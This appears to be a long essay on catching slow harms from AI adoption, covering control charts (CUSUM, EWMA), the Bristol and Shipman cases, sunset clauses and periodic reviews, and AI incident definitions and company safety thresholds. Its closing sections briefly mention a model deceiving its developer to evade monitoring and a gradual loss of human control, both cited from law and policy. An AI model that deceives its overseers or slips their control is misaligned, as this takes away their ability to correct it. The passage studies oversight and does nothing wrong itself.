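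baseline ± L × σ × √(λ ÷ (2 − λ) × (1 − (1 − λ)²ᵗ))

With λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938, the limits settle just under one standard deviation from the baseline. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares the average run lengths of the three charts.

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) | EWMA (λ = 0.2, L = 2.938) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 | 465 |
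| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The CUSUM and EWMA charts detect a one-standard-deviation shift about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart, with fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster at detecting big jumps, so people often run it alongside a CUSUM.

These figures are for charts that detect both rises and falls. The CUSUM formula above detects only falls, which halves its false alarms. Its average run length is 931 readings when nothing has changed and still 10.4 after a one-standard-deviation fall, according to *XCHART Statement*, a software manual. Statisticians have proposed many refinements since, but *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) found that the standard CUSUM and EWMA charts did better than newer versions with extra alarm rules.

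### The skill index on a CUSUM chart

In the running example, true skill falls by a quarter of a point each quarter, or 0.125 standard deviations. Ignoring noise, z(t) is 0.125 × t, which first exceeds k in quarter 5. S then grows by more each quarter, reaching 4.5 in quarter 12 and 5.6 in quarter 13, when the alarm sounds and the staff have lost 3.25 points. An EWMA chart with the settings above would signal in quarter 12, after a loss of 3 points.

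Noise makes the date of the alarm uncertain, but the CUSUM is still far better than the original 8-point alarm.

| Rule | Chance it has sounded after four years of decline | Chance of a false alarm in ten steady years |
|---|---|---|
| Drop of 8 points since last quarter | 5% | 9% |
| Any reading below 94 (a Shewhart limit) | 54% | 5% |
| CUSUM | At least 91% | About 4% |

Most of the improvement over the original alarm comes from the fixed baseline. A Shewhart chart that compares every reading with 100 has a better than even chance of detecting the decline within four years, because the gap keeps growing until a single reading is low enough to trigger a signal. Adding up deviations over time, as the CUSUM does, helps more when a loss stops early. If skill fell by 2 points and then stayed at 98, the Shewhart chart would take 11 years on average to signal, and the CUSUM would take about two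 and a half.

Published tables usually assume a sudden, lasting shift, so they are only a rough guide to gradual decline. *Statistical Process Control* (Knoth, 2024) provides software that also calculates average run lengths under steady drift.

### The same chart with a moving baseline

Suppose the managers instead compare each reading with the mean of the previous four quarters. Those readings are 2.5 quarters old on average, so the latest one should fall below their mean by 2.5 × 0.25 = 0.625 points, or about 0.31 standard deviations. Since k is 0.5, a typical quarter subtracts 0.19 from S, and on average nothing accumulates, however long the decline lasts. A chance run of low readings cannot raise S for long either, because each unusually low reading also lowers the baseline for the next four.

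This is a statistical form of Pauly's shifting baseline, and it keeps the chart from detecting the decline even though the managers have the right formula and accurate data. The average gap would exceed k only if skill fell by more than 1.6 points a year. Doubling the window to eight quarters would raise the gap to 0.56 standard deviations, but the alarm would still take more than 20 years to sound, ignoring noise.

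Moving baselines are common in monitoring systems. Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, describe updating each hospital's expected results from a moving window of past data, and mention a disease-surveillance system that compares new figures with the very recent past. A moving baseline is sensible for outbreaks, which can develop within days, and it avoids false alarms when the population changes for harmless reasons. An organisation could keep these benefits and run a second chart with a fixed baseline to detect slow drift.

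### Bristol and Shipman

Two British medical scandals led statisticians to ask whether such methods could have given earlier warning. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary in the early 1990s, babies who had open-heart surgery died at about twice the rate of those at other specialist centres. Harold Shipman, a general practitioner (GP), murdered more than 200 of his patients between 1975 and 1998, and police caught him only after he clumsily forged a will.

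Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, went back through the records with the sequential probability ratio test, a close relative of the CUSUM. It adds up the same logarithms but has both an upper and a lower limit. As Lauritzen (2004) explains in *The Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, the user decides that the change is real if the total rises above log((1 − β) ÷ α), decides that nothing has changed if it falls below log(β ÷ (1 − α)), and otherwise waits for more data. α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm and β the acceptable chance of a miss. If both are 1%, the limits are 4.6 and −4.6. A CUSUM in effect restarts this test whenever the total drops to zero.

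Risk adjustment means allowing for how likely each patient was to die anyway. *Debate* describes a risk-adjusted CUSUM that tests for doubled odds of death. When a patient with an expected risk p dies, it adds log(2 ÷ (1 + p)) to a running total, and when the patient survives, it subtracts log(1 + p). A death adds 0.60 if the patient's risk was 10%, but only 0.29 if it was 50%. A surgeon therefore does not set off the alarm just by taking on the sickest patients.

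The test could have raised an alarm about surgery on babies at Bristol after the 1991 Cardiac Surgical Register was published. It could have raised one about deaths among Shipman's patients aged 65 and over in 1985 or not until 1997, depending on the data source and what the researchers compared him with. The same test showed no significant deviation from expected performance for a team of heart surgeons in London.

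Spiegelhalter and Best (2004), in *Shipman's statistical legacy*, describe a woman Shipman killed in January 1986 as the 65th of his 260 confirmed or probable victims, so an alarm at the end of 1985 might have prevented nearly 200 deaths. But they call this detection only theoretical, because nobody had data on death rates among GPs' patients at the time. The researchers also knew where to look, and their choice of comparison shifted the alarm date by 12 years.

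Shipman's later record shows why it mattered to add up the excess from year to year. *Could maths have caught Shipman?* (Thomas, 2003) reports that his excess was at first about ten deaths a year, averaging 1.7 standard deviations, and grew to nearly 40 deaths and 6.6 standard deviations in 1998. At 1.7 standard deviations, a single year has only about a 10% chance of passing a three-standard-deviation limit. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 would gain 1.2 a year on average and, ignoring noise, pass a limit of 5 in the fifth year.

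### Too few readings

Factories may take a reading every few minutes, but many social indicators arrive once a year or less. At one reading a year, a chart that needs ten readings to detect a change would take a decade. The simplest remedy is to measure more often or test more people each time. If the organisation tested enough staff to halve the noise in the skill index, the CUSUM would signal in quarter 8, after a loss of 2 points. Larger samples would not reduce noise that affects everyone at once, such as an unusually hard set of questions.

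With yearly data, the usual limit of h = 5 is also stricter than most people need, since it gives a false alarm only once in 931 years on average. According to the tables in *XCHART Statement*, lowering h to 3 shortens the average time to detect a one-standard-deviation fall from 10.4 years to 6.4. False alarms would then come every 118 years on average, which most organisations could accept.

The chart can also be given a head start by setting S to half of h at the beginning instead of zero. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* reports that this cuts the average wait to detect a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 readings to 6.35, while the average run length with no change falls only from 465 to 430. A head start suits an organisation that begins its chart on the day an AI tool arrives and already suspects trouble. On the skill index, it would move the alarm from quarter 13 to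 quarter 11.

A chart can detect slow drift even in sparse data if the noise is small. Americans' trust in each other fell by about half a point every two years between 1972 and 2018, and a survey of 1,500 people has a sampling standard deviation of about 1.2 points. If the decline had been steady, surveys had come every two years and sampling had been the only source of noise, a CUSUM chart with the 1972 level as its baseline would have signalled at the sixth survey after 1972, when trust had fallen only about 3 points. The 1972 figure was itself noisy, so the signal could have come several surveys earlier or later.

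### Readings that resemble their neighbours

The run lengths above assume that each reading's noise is independent of the last. Social indicators are often autocorrelated, meaning that neighbouring readings tend to be high or low together. A recession or a demoralising reorganisation can depress scores for several quarters, and the CUSUM would add up those scores as if each were independent evidence. If neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further step, the variance of a long sum is (1 + 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 3 times as large as with independent readings, which makes false alarms much more common.

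One remedy is to predict each reading from the previous one, using a relationship estimated in the baseline period, and chart the prediction errors. This restores the intended false-alarm rate but makes real changes harder to detect, because a lasting fall in the indicator soon lowers the predictions too. With a correlation of 0.5, a fall of one standard deviation in the indicator becomes a fall of only 0.58 standard deviations in the errors, and the average wait for an alarm rises from about 10 readings to nearly 30. The prediction formula must also stay fixed, because repeatedly re-estimating the normal level would bring back the moving baseline. Analysts should still check now and then whether the correlation has changed, since rising autocorrelation (the sign of critical slowing down) would also make false alarms more frequent.

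Seasons cause a similar problem. Scores might dip every summer, when experienced staff are on holiday, and the usual remedy is to compare each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier. On the skill index, that comparison shows an average fall of 1 point, or 0.5 standard deviations, which equals k, so on average S still does not grow. A safer method is to estimate each season's usual effect from the first few years, subtract it from every later reading, and keep comparing the result with the original baseline. With four years of data, the estimate for each season rests on only four readings, so it will be rough at first.

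### When nobody knows what normal was

An indicator may have only a short period that everyone accepts as normal, or none at all. If the organisation sets its baseline by averaging four readings, the baseline has a standard error of 1 point. If it comes out 1 point too high, steady skill looks like a fall of half a standard deviation, and the average wait for a false alarm drops from 931 quarters to 38. If it comes out 1 point too low, the alarm for the real decline comes in quarter 17 instead of 13.

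This kind of error affected English hospitals when the government set targets for reducing infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics. Each hospital trust's target depended on its count in a single year, 2003–04. Taunton and Somerset happened to have 23 cases that year, after 37 the year before. It then had 40, 41 and 38, and failed its target in three of the next four years. Spiegelhalter and colleagues recommend a baseline that draws on several periods, or one that adjusts for the tendency of more ordinary years to follow unusually good ones.

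Wider limits can reduce the false alarms that come from an uncertain baseline. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an example in which the user estimates the baseline from 100 readings and widens the limits by raising L from 2.938 to 3.384, to be 90% sure that false alarms are as rare as intended. But collecting 100 quarterly readings would take 25 years, and an organisation with four readings would need a much larger adjustment.

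If there is no good past baseline, the organisation can measure against a required level instead. For example, if staff need a score of 95 to catch enough of the AI tool's mistakes, it could chart how far scores fall below 95. This shows whether staff are skilled enough, but it will not reveal an early decline from 100 to 96.

Other people's results can also serve as the baseline, as they did for Bristol. *An initial synthesis of statistical sources* (Spiegelhalter, 1999) found that deaths after children's heart surgery fell at other centres between 1988 and 1995 but apparently not at Bristol. A chart comparing Bristol with its own past might have shown nothing wrong, because the problem was a failure to improve. But comparing firms with each other would miss a loss of skill that affected them all, so both baselines are worth using. When Spiegelhalter and colleagues applied the two kinds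 of CUSUM to stroke deaths at Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust that became notorious for poor care, both gave an alert in the quarter from July to September 2007.

### Watching many indicators at once

Looking repeatedly at the same data makes chance findings more likely. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* cites McPherson's calculation that ten unadjusted looks at accumulating trial data raise a 5% false-positive rate to nearly 20%. A chart's average run length accounts for repeated looks at one indicator, but not for looking at many indicators.

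Suppose a government checks 20 independent indicators of AI's effects every quarter with the one-sided CUSUM. Each has about a 4% chance of a false alarm in ten years, so the chance of at least one false alarm is about 56%. Raising h from 5 to 6 cuts that to 27% and delays the alarm on the skill index by only one quarter, so a somewhat higher limit is usually worthwhile when there are many charts.

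With thousands of charts, limits high enough to prevent every false alarm would leave many real problems undetected. Statisticians therefore often control the false discovery rate, the share of alarms that are false. England's healthcare regulator could run about 200,000 CUSUMs, one for each of some 1,200 patient groups at each of 160 hospital trusts. Spiegelhalter and colleagues found that keeping the false discovery rate below 10% generally meant setting the alarm threshold at a level that results had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching if nothing was wrong. They then fixed the threshold there, because one that moved with the data was hard to justify to the public.

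After combining small patient groups, the system produced about 30 alerts a quarter. Of 85 alerts between August 2007 and July 2008, the regulator pursued 42 with the hospitals. In 2009–10, about 30% of the mortality alerts it handled led to an improvement plan. These figures suggest a large monitoring system can be manageable, but they do not measure how many problems this one missed.

False alarms do more harm when an alarm could amount to an accusation of murder. *Following Shipman* (2003) tested CUSUMs on the death rates of 1,009 GPs, and 33 of them, including Shipman, crossed a threshold designed to detect a rise of two standard deviations. At that rate, a system covering the roughly 27,000 GPs in England and Wales would have flagged nearly 900. Spiegelhalter and Best describe a version that raised 12 alarms, one of them for Shipman. The other 11 doctors had many patients who died in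 care homes, which probably explained their figures.

### After a signal

A signal is evidence that an indicator has changed, but it does not show why or whether the change has harmed anyone. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommend using these charts to decide where to investigate, and checking in stages instead of treating a signal as proof of wrongdoing.

When a hospital set off an alert, England's healthcare regulator first checked whether the hospital's record-keeping or mix of patients explained it. This check is sensible, but it can delay action when an innocent explanation is plausible. Mid Staffordshire had been setting off alerts since mid-2007 and repeatedly blamed how it coded its records. An investigation that began in March 2008 found sustained excess deaths and many organisational failures.

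A standard formula uses S and the number of readings since S was last at zero to estimate the current level, and so the size of the change. For the skill index, ignoring noise, it gives 97.75 at the time of the alarm, when true skill is already down to 96.75. The formula assumes a sudden shift, but skill has declined steadily, so the result is an average over the past nine quarters and understates how much skill the staff have lost.

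The managers also have to decide how to restart the chart. If skill keeps falling and they reset S to zero but keep the baseline at 100, the alarm will sound again after about four quarters. If they accept the new level as the baseline, it will take another 13. Accepting the new level without having learned something that justifies it would repeat what NASA's managers did with the damaged O-rings.

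## Reviews set by the calendar: sunset clauses and scheduled reassessment

Many slow harms aren't tracked on any chart, and when a chart does signal a problem, people can explain the signal away. A law or contract can instead require a review on a set date, whether or not anything seems wrong, so critics don't have to prove harm to get a hearing.

### What happens if nobody acts

A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless someone renews it. A mandatory review requires someone to reassess the law by a set date, but the law stays in force unless someone changes it. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals* divides a typical sunset law into a threat of elimination, which forces a decision, and a framework for evaluating past performance, which is the only part a mandatory review shares.

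A power with a sunset clause ends unless its supporters win a vote to keep it, while a power under mandatory review continues unless its critics win a vote to change it. A sunset clause is therefore the stronger tool against a power that may be doing slow harm, but it is risky for a safeguard. For example, federal inspections of high-risk chemical plants for security against terrorism stopped in July 2023 because the US Congress let the programme expire, although nobody had shown the inspections were unnecessary. An organisation that adopts an AI tool could set an end date for permission to use it, just as Boeing's authorisation from the FAA lasts three years, and leave the duty to test staff without an end date.

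### How often US states ended agencies

Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, and by 1982 about 35 other states had followed. In Texas, an agency usually closes after 12 years unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it. Before the vote, staff investigate the agency and publish a report, and a commission made up mostly of legislators holds public hearings.

*The Status of Sunset in the States* (Stephens, 1982) reports a survey of the states with sunset laws, carried out for the campaign group Common Cause. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) collects later results from 11 states, and *Sunset in Texas* (Sunset Advisory Commission, 2025) gives totals for Texas.

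| Where | Period | Reviews | Share ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 states (Stephens) | 1976–1981 | Nearly 1,500 | Almost 20% |
| 11 states (Baugus and Bose) | 2005–2014 | 505 | 21% |
| The same states without Ohio | 2006–2014 | 231 | 11% |
| Texas (Sunset Advisory Commission) | 1977–2025 | 603 | 7%, and another 9% merged or transferred |

Ohio raises the average because it reviews many small boards and temporary committees. According to *Is the sun setting on the Texas sunset law?*, most of the agencies that closed in Texas in the early years were also minor. Closing an agency does not necessarily end its work. The Texas Lottery Commission closed in September 2025 after legislators declined to pass a bill to save it, but they moved the lottery to another department and gave it a new end date in 2029.

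Stephens thought the number of closures was the wrong measure of success, because the aim was to make agencies work better, and legislatures had modified about a third of the agencies reviewed. That is fair, but it is hard to tell whether the changes helped, because almost half of the states said that a lack of information about agencies' performance was a major problem. A deadline can make legislators review an agency even when they have nothing to compare its performance with.

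The evidence on how sunset laws affect state budgets and economies is inconclusive. The Texas commission estimates that its reviews have returned $17 for every dollar spent on them, while a dissertation that Baugus and Bose cite found no significant difference in spending between states with and without sunset laws. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* links adopting such a law to a 27% rise in GDP per person within ten years. That seems far too large an effect for reviewing agencies, and it shrinks when the researchers exclude poorly matched states. Their suggestion that most of the gains came early, before agencies learned how to survive a review, is more believable.

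### Renewing surveillance powers

In 2001 and 2004 Congress gave the US government new surveillance powers and set three of the most controversial to expire at the end of 2005. Liu (2021), in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*, lists eight extensions before the powers lapsed in March 2020. One extension, for two months, was part of a defence spending law.

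The most important change came in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was using one of these powers to collect phone records in bulk. The powers expired on June 1, and the next day Congress restored them with new limits. The deadline gave reformers leverage, but Congress had already extended the powers six times without imposing those limits, so the leak probably mattered at least as much.

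Another power, Section 702 of the same Act, lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from US companies without a court order for each target. Every renewal since 2008 has set a new end date, and Congress has generally amended the law when renewing it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). In 2024 it wrote into law the FBI's internal rules for searching the data for Americans' communications. Such searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The FBI had those rules before Congress acted, so the renewal does not explain the whole drop, though the approaching deadline may have encouraged the FBI to be stricter.

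Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, after a series of short extensions. Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) describes progress towards a deal until President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, as acting intelligence director, and Democrats refused to renew the surveillance power while he was the president's pick. The lapse therefore depended as much on an appointment as on whether the surveillance was justified.

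The lapse did not stop the surveillance either. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that court authorisations in force when the law lapsed continue until they expire, which is thought to be in March 2027. By November, supporters hoped to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill before the newly elected Congress took office. Demand Progress's *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) objects that this would avoid an open debate.

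British renewals of counter-terrorism powers have often been perfunctory. The University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* reports that only four members of the House of Lords spoke in a 2003 debate on renewing a power to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely, and that 13 MPs attended a 2006 debate on the orders that replaced it. In 2016 a committee of MPs spent 32 minutes on renewing the next version for five years. One member complained that nobody had explained how the powers had worked over the previous five years.

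A court ruling, rather than a renewal vote, led Parliament to replace indefinite detention in 2005. But automatic expiry can still matter. A power to hold terrorism suspects for 28 days without charge lapsed in January 2011 after a new government decided not to renew it. The limit went back to 14 days without ministers having to pass a law.

A power without an end date may never come up for another vote. Congress's 2001 authorisation of military force has no end date, and presidents have used it for more than two decades, including against groups that did not exist in 2001. Lauenroth (2025), in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, argues that an end date would almost certainly have made the authorisation narrower over time. That is plausible, though judging by its record with the surveillance powers, Congress might have renewed it several times first.

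### Thirty years with one lead standard

The US Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its air-quality standards every five years and revise them if necessary. An existing standard stays in force until the EPA revises it. In 1978 the EPA limited lead in air to 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre and kept that limit for 30 years, although evidence grew that lead was harmful at much lower levels. Five reviews were due in that time. Legal Planet's *DC Circuit upholds air pollution standards for lead* (2010) says the agency did some staff studies in the late 1980s but never formally completed a review, and did nothing about the standard after 1991.

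An environmental group sued, and in 2005 a court ordered the EPA to complete a review by September 2008. The agency got the deadline extended to October 15, according to EPA's *Regulatory Actions*. It then cut the limit to 0.15 micrograms, a tenth of the old one.

The schedule failed for decades, but it made the lawsuit possible because the group could show that the EPA had missed a legal deadline, which is much easier than proving that a particular level of lead had harmed particular people. A review duty is therefore more useful if outsiders can enforce it. The old limit probably did less damage than might be expected from its age, because removing lead from gasoline had already cleaned most of the air, leaving places near smelters and similar plants as the main concern.

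In its next decision on lead, in 2016, the EPA kept the 2008 limit (EPA's *Timeline of Lead (Pb) National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS)*). The decision took eight years instead of five, but the agency at least had to explain why the limit was still adequate.

### Ten-yearly reviews of nuclear plants

The periodic safety review of nuclear plants is the closest existing model for reviewing slow harm. In much of the world, plants go through one usually every ten years, in addition to routine inspections. European Union law requires a review at least that often. The operator carries out the review and the regulator checks it.

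Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency lists 14 factors to examine, including the plant's actual condition, its safety culture, the ageing of equipment and lessons from other plants. The operator also has to consider the findings together, because weaknesses that are tolerable individually may be dangerous in combination. A review of this kind might have helped with the 737 MAX, where nobody had to assess the operational risk of the whole aircraft.

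Most importantly, the operator compares the plant with current standards as well as with the standards it was built to. Where the plant falls short, the operator must make reasonably practicable improvements or justify leaving it as it is. In 2021, for example, France's regulator set conditions for running 32 reactors beyond 40 years, partly to bring their safety closer to that of a much newer design. Reviewers who compared each reactor only with its previous review could have found no change and missed how far expectations had risen.

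The United States does not require these reviews. Its regulator relies on continuous oversight, and when an owner applies to extend a plant's 40-year licence, it separately checks how the plant will manage ageing. This approach can work if inspectors act on what they learn as they go, and serious nuclear accidents are too rare for accident records to show which system is safer. But AI oversight has no comparable body of resident inspectors, so a scheduled review would duplicate less existing work.

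In a similar review, the organisation with the skill index would examine how much skill staff have lost since the first test, what else has changed, and whether staff are still skilled enough to check the tool now in use. Even staff who had lost no skill might not be able to check a new tool adequately if it made subtler mistakes.

### How often to review

Suppose skill falls by r points a year and the organisation can tolerate a loss of at most L points. Once a review finds the problem, retraining or other changes take D years to stop the decline. In the worst case, the decline begins just after a review, continues until the next one T years later, and then continues for another D years. The total loss is r × (T + D), which must not exceed L, so:

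T ≤ L ÷ r − D

In the running example, r is 1 point a year. If L is 5 points and D is 2 years, the organisation should hold a review at least every 3 years. This interval shrinks quickly as the decline speeds up.

| Loss per year | Longest interval between reviews |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 8 years |
| 1 point | 3 years |
| 2 points | 6 months |
| 2.5 points or more | None is short enough |

In the last case the organisation would have to respond faster, or put safeguards in place before introducing the tool. Nobody knows r in advance, so it makes sense to assume the fastest plausible decline, start with short intervals, and lengthen them if the results are reassuring.

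The rule also assumes that a review notices any loss, however small. If it reliably notices only losses of at least m points, a loss just under m could escape one review and grow until the next. The limit then becomes:

T ≤ (L − m) ÷ r − D

With m at 2 points, the interval falls from three years to one. Testing more people at each review would lower m and allow a longer interval. Even with perfect measurement, the loss could reach 7 points if the organisation planned a review after three years but held it two years late.

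### Scheduled duties for AI and platforms

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of prohibited and high-risk uses of AI. The Commission must also report on matters such as supervision and transparency by August 2028 and on the whole Act by August 2029, and repeat each report every four years. The reviews are mandatory, but the existing rules continue if the Commission recommends no changes.

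The larger reviews have not yet produced any results, and four years between them may be too long. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and most of its duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. If a new law took as long, a harm that began just after one review could continue for about nine years. The yearly check could lead to faster action because the Commission can add some high-risk uses without new legislation. Political pressure can also prompt proposals outside the review schedule. In November 2025, long before the first major report was due, the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems.

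California's SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's main definitions by January 1, 2027, and each year after, but only legislators can adopt them. In Texas, sunset reviewers must now ask how an agency oversees any AI it uses and how AI affects its work. These questions are useful, but with 12 years between reviews and two more for a response to take effect, a loss of one point a year could reach 14 points.

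The EU's Digital Services Act has produced more so far. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess risks every year, including those to public debate, elections and mental health. They must also pay for an annual independent audit. Companies published their first assessments in late 2024, and a coalition of civil society groups complained that these contained too little data to show whether the companies' measures worked. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how its addictive features could harm users.

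That finding suggests that a regulator can enforce a yearly duty before it has proved how much harm a product caused. But the companies choose most of their own measures, and the law does not require them to compare each year with a fixed starting point. They need to keep the supporting documents for only three years, so a regulator tracing a ten-year decline might find the early data gone.

### Lobbying, uncertainty and the previous review

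Every renewal gives interested groups another chance to lobby. In Stephens's survey, a third of the states said they heard only from licensed professionals about sunset reviews, and pressure from professional associations was the main reason legislators rejected reviewers' recommendations. Most public hearings drew 25 people or fewer. AI companies would probably have a similar advantage over people who had lost a little skill or trust. But lobbyists can also block a bill quietly when there is no deadline, and a sunset review gives an agency's critics a rare chance to raise problems that a committee would otherwise ignore.

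End dates can also deter investment. Suppose a hospital needs 12 years to recover the cost of an AI system and must renew its permission every three years. If each renewal has a 90% chance of success, the hospital has only a 73% chance (0.9³) of keeping the system for all 12 years. If clear renewal conditions raise each chance to 99%, the overall chance rises to 97%. A mandatory review creates less uncertainty because permission continues by default, but it makes delay easier. One compromise is to let permission continue but add a requirement if the review is late, such as having a second person check a sample of the tool's work until the review is complete.

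Even a punctual, independent review can fail if it measures change only since the previous review. Suppose the organisation acts only when a review finds a loss of at least 4 points. If reviews happen every three years and the scores contain no noise, each review would find a loss of 3 points since the last, and after four reviews staff would have lost 12 points without anyone acting. If the loss were measured from the first test, it would reach 6 points at the second review and the managers would have to respond.

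## Setting thresholds for slow harms from AI

AI laws and company safety policies already contain triggers, but nearly all are for sudden or catastrophic harm. None would require the organisation with the skill index to respond if the index fell ten points in ten years.

### Incidents in AI law

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider of a high-risk system must report such an incident, normally within 15 days of learning about it.

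The word "indirectly" makes this fairly broad. If an AI tool wrongly calls a scan clear and a doctor agrees, the patient's death could count even though a person made the decision. But a doctor who has lost skill through years of using the tool might miss a tumour on a day when the tool is off. In that case the AI has not malfunctioned, and the hospital would probably record an ordinary human error. A decline in people's trust in each other is not on the list.

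California's SB 53 is narrower. A "critical safety incident" under that law is any of the following:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and a death or injury results
- a developer loses control of a model, and a death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm
- a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

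Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Suppose staff at 1,000 hospitals have lost skill, and each hospital has one extra death a year as a result. That adds up to 1,000 deaths a year, 20 times the threshold of 50, but no single incident caused them.

The clause on deception is the most useful one for human control, because it applies even if nobody has been hurt. But it would not cover people who stop checking an AI system of their own accord. Slow harms need their own triggers. Stretching either definition to include them would probably be a mistake, since a developer cannot report a ten-year decline within 15 days of its happening.

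### What company thresholds measure

AI companies' safety policies mostly use capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do and so can apply before it has harmed anyone. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) notes that leading developers typically assess three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and a sudden loss of control. A gradual loss of control is harder for a developer to prevent because it comes from AI that is good at many tasks, which is what customers want. Chin therefore expects much of the work of preventing it to fall to the people who bring AI into workplaces and public life.

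Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) has four thresholds, all concerned with catastrophe. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

| Trigger | Loss of skill | Loss of trust | Loss of human control |
|---|---|---|---|
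| EU "serious incident" | Only if an AI incident then does serious harm | Only if it involves a breach of rights | Only if it leads to one of the four results |
| SB 53 "critical safety incident" | No | No | If a model deceives its developer, or escapes control and injures someone |
| Anthropic: chemical and biological weapons (two thresholds) | No | No | No |
| Anthropic: high-stakes sabotage | No | No | Partly, since it considers how heavily people rely on AI |
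| Anthropic: automated research | No | No | Partly, since it considers how far AI is speeding up its own development |
| OpenAI: Critical cybersecurity | No | No | No |

Anthropic does not claim that these thresholds cover everything, and says that its usage policy and research on social effects address other concerns. Its threshold for automated research comes closest to detecting drift. It can be met if AI capabilities improve twice as fast as they would have without much help from AI, and automation plausibly explains much of the gain. Because the comparison is with that slower rate rather than the previous month's, progress could meet the threshold by speeding up a little each month.

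### Nine versions in three years

A threshold offers little protection if the company can move it whenever a model gets close. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, and its log lists eight versions up to May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Another took effect in July.

Some of the changes relaxed a requirement that the company had just found hard to meet. In 2024 it completed a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval between tests to six months, saying that this would avoid rushed work. On February 10, 2026, it said that its newest model could not yet fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, but that this was getting harder to rule out. Two weeks later it dropped the threshold based on that ability and kept only a higher one.

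Each change has a plausible reason, and not all of them weakened the policy. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. But a reader who compared each version only with the one before could miss how far the policy had moved since 2023.

The largest change came on February 24, 2026. Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if they did not. Version 3.0 removed that promise. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons:

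- Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests could not show that the risk was high either, and by the time slower laboratory studies finished, stronger models were available.
- Governments had moved slowly on AI safety.
- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. A RAND report called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

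The policy adds that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Another reason, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have forced it to stop.

Critics thought Anthropic was loosening its promises as they began to matter. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely believe Anthropic broke its commitments. Chris Painter, a director at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, called the change understandable but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge in the wake of the Pentagon's pressure*. The worry is reasonable, because when a company decides case by case, each decision can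 look close enough to the last to seem acceptable.

Williams and Freund were also critical at first but later became more favourable. They point out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards, that the old promise had an escape clause for when competitors did less, and that openly dropping a promise is better than keeping one the company would not follow. They also noticed that Anthropic's default has changed from strong future safeguards, which it might relax if rivals did not match them, to weaker ones, which it will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. If every company did this, they could all end up waiting for each other to act first.

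The argument about competitors is a good reason not to pause while others continue, but it does not explain why Anthropic removed the lower research threshold. The company could have kept the threshold and required itself to publish its evidence on reaching it, which would have been much less of a burden than a pause.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework in August 2026, after its Astra model neared the Critical level for cybersecurity. On September 1 OpenAI announced that Astra had met that level and needed stronger safeguards. Barkett and colleagues proposed checking whether such revisions follow new safety information or competitors' moves. OpenAI's revision followed the Hugging Face breach, a serious one, which suggests the company was responding to new safety information. Anthropic's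 pause decision is harder to classify, because the company cited both competitors' behaviour and what it had learned about testing.

### A threshold the company may have passed without noticing

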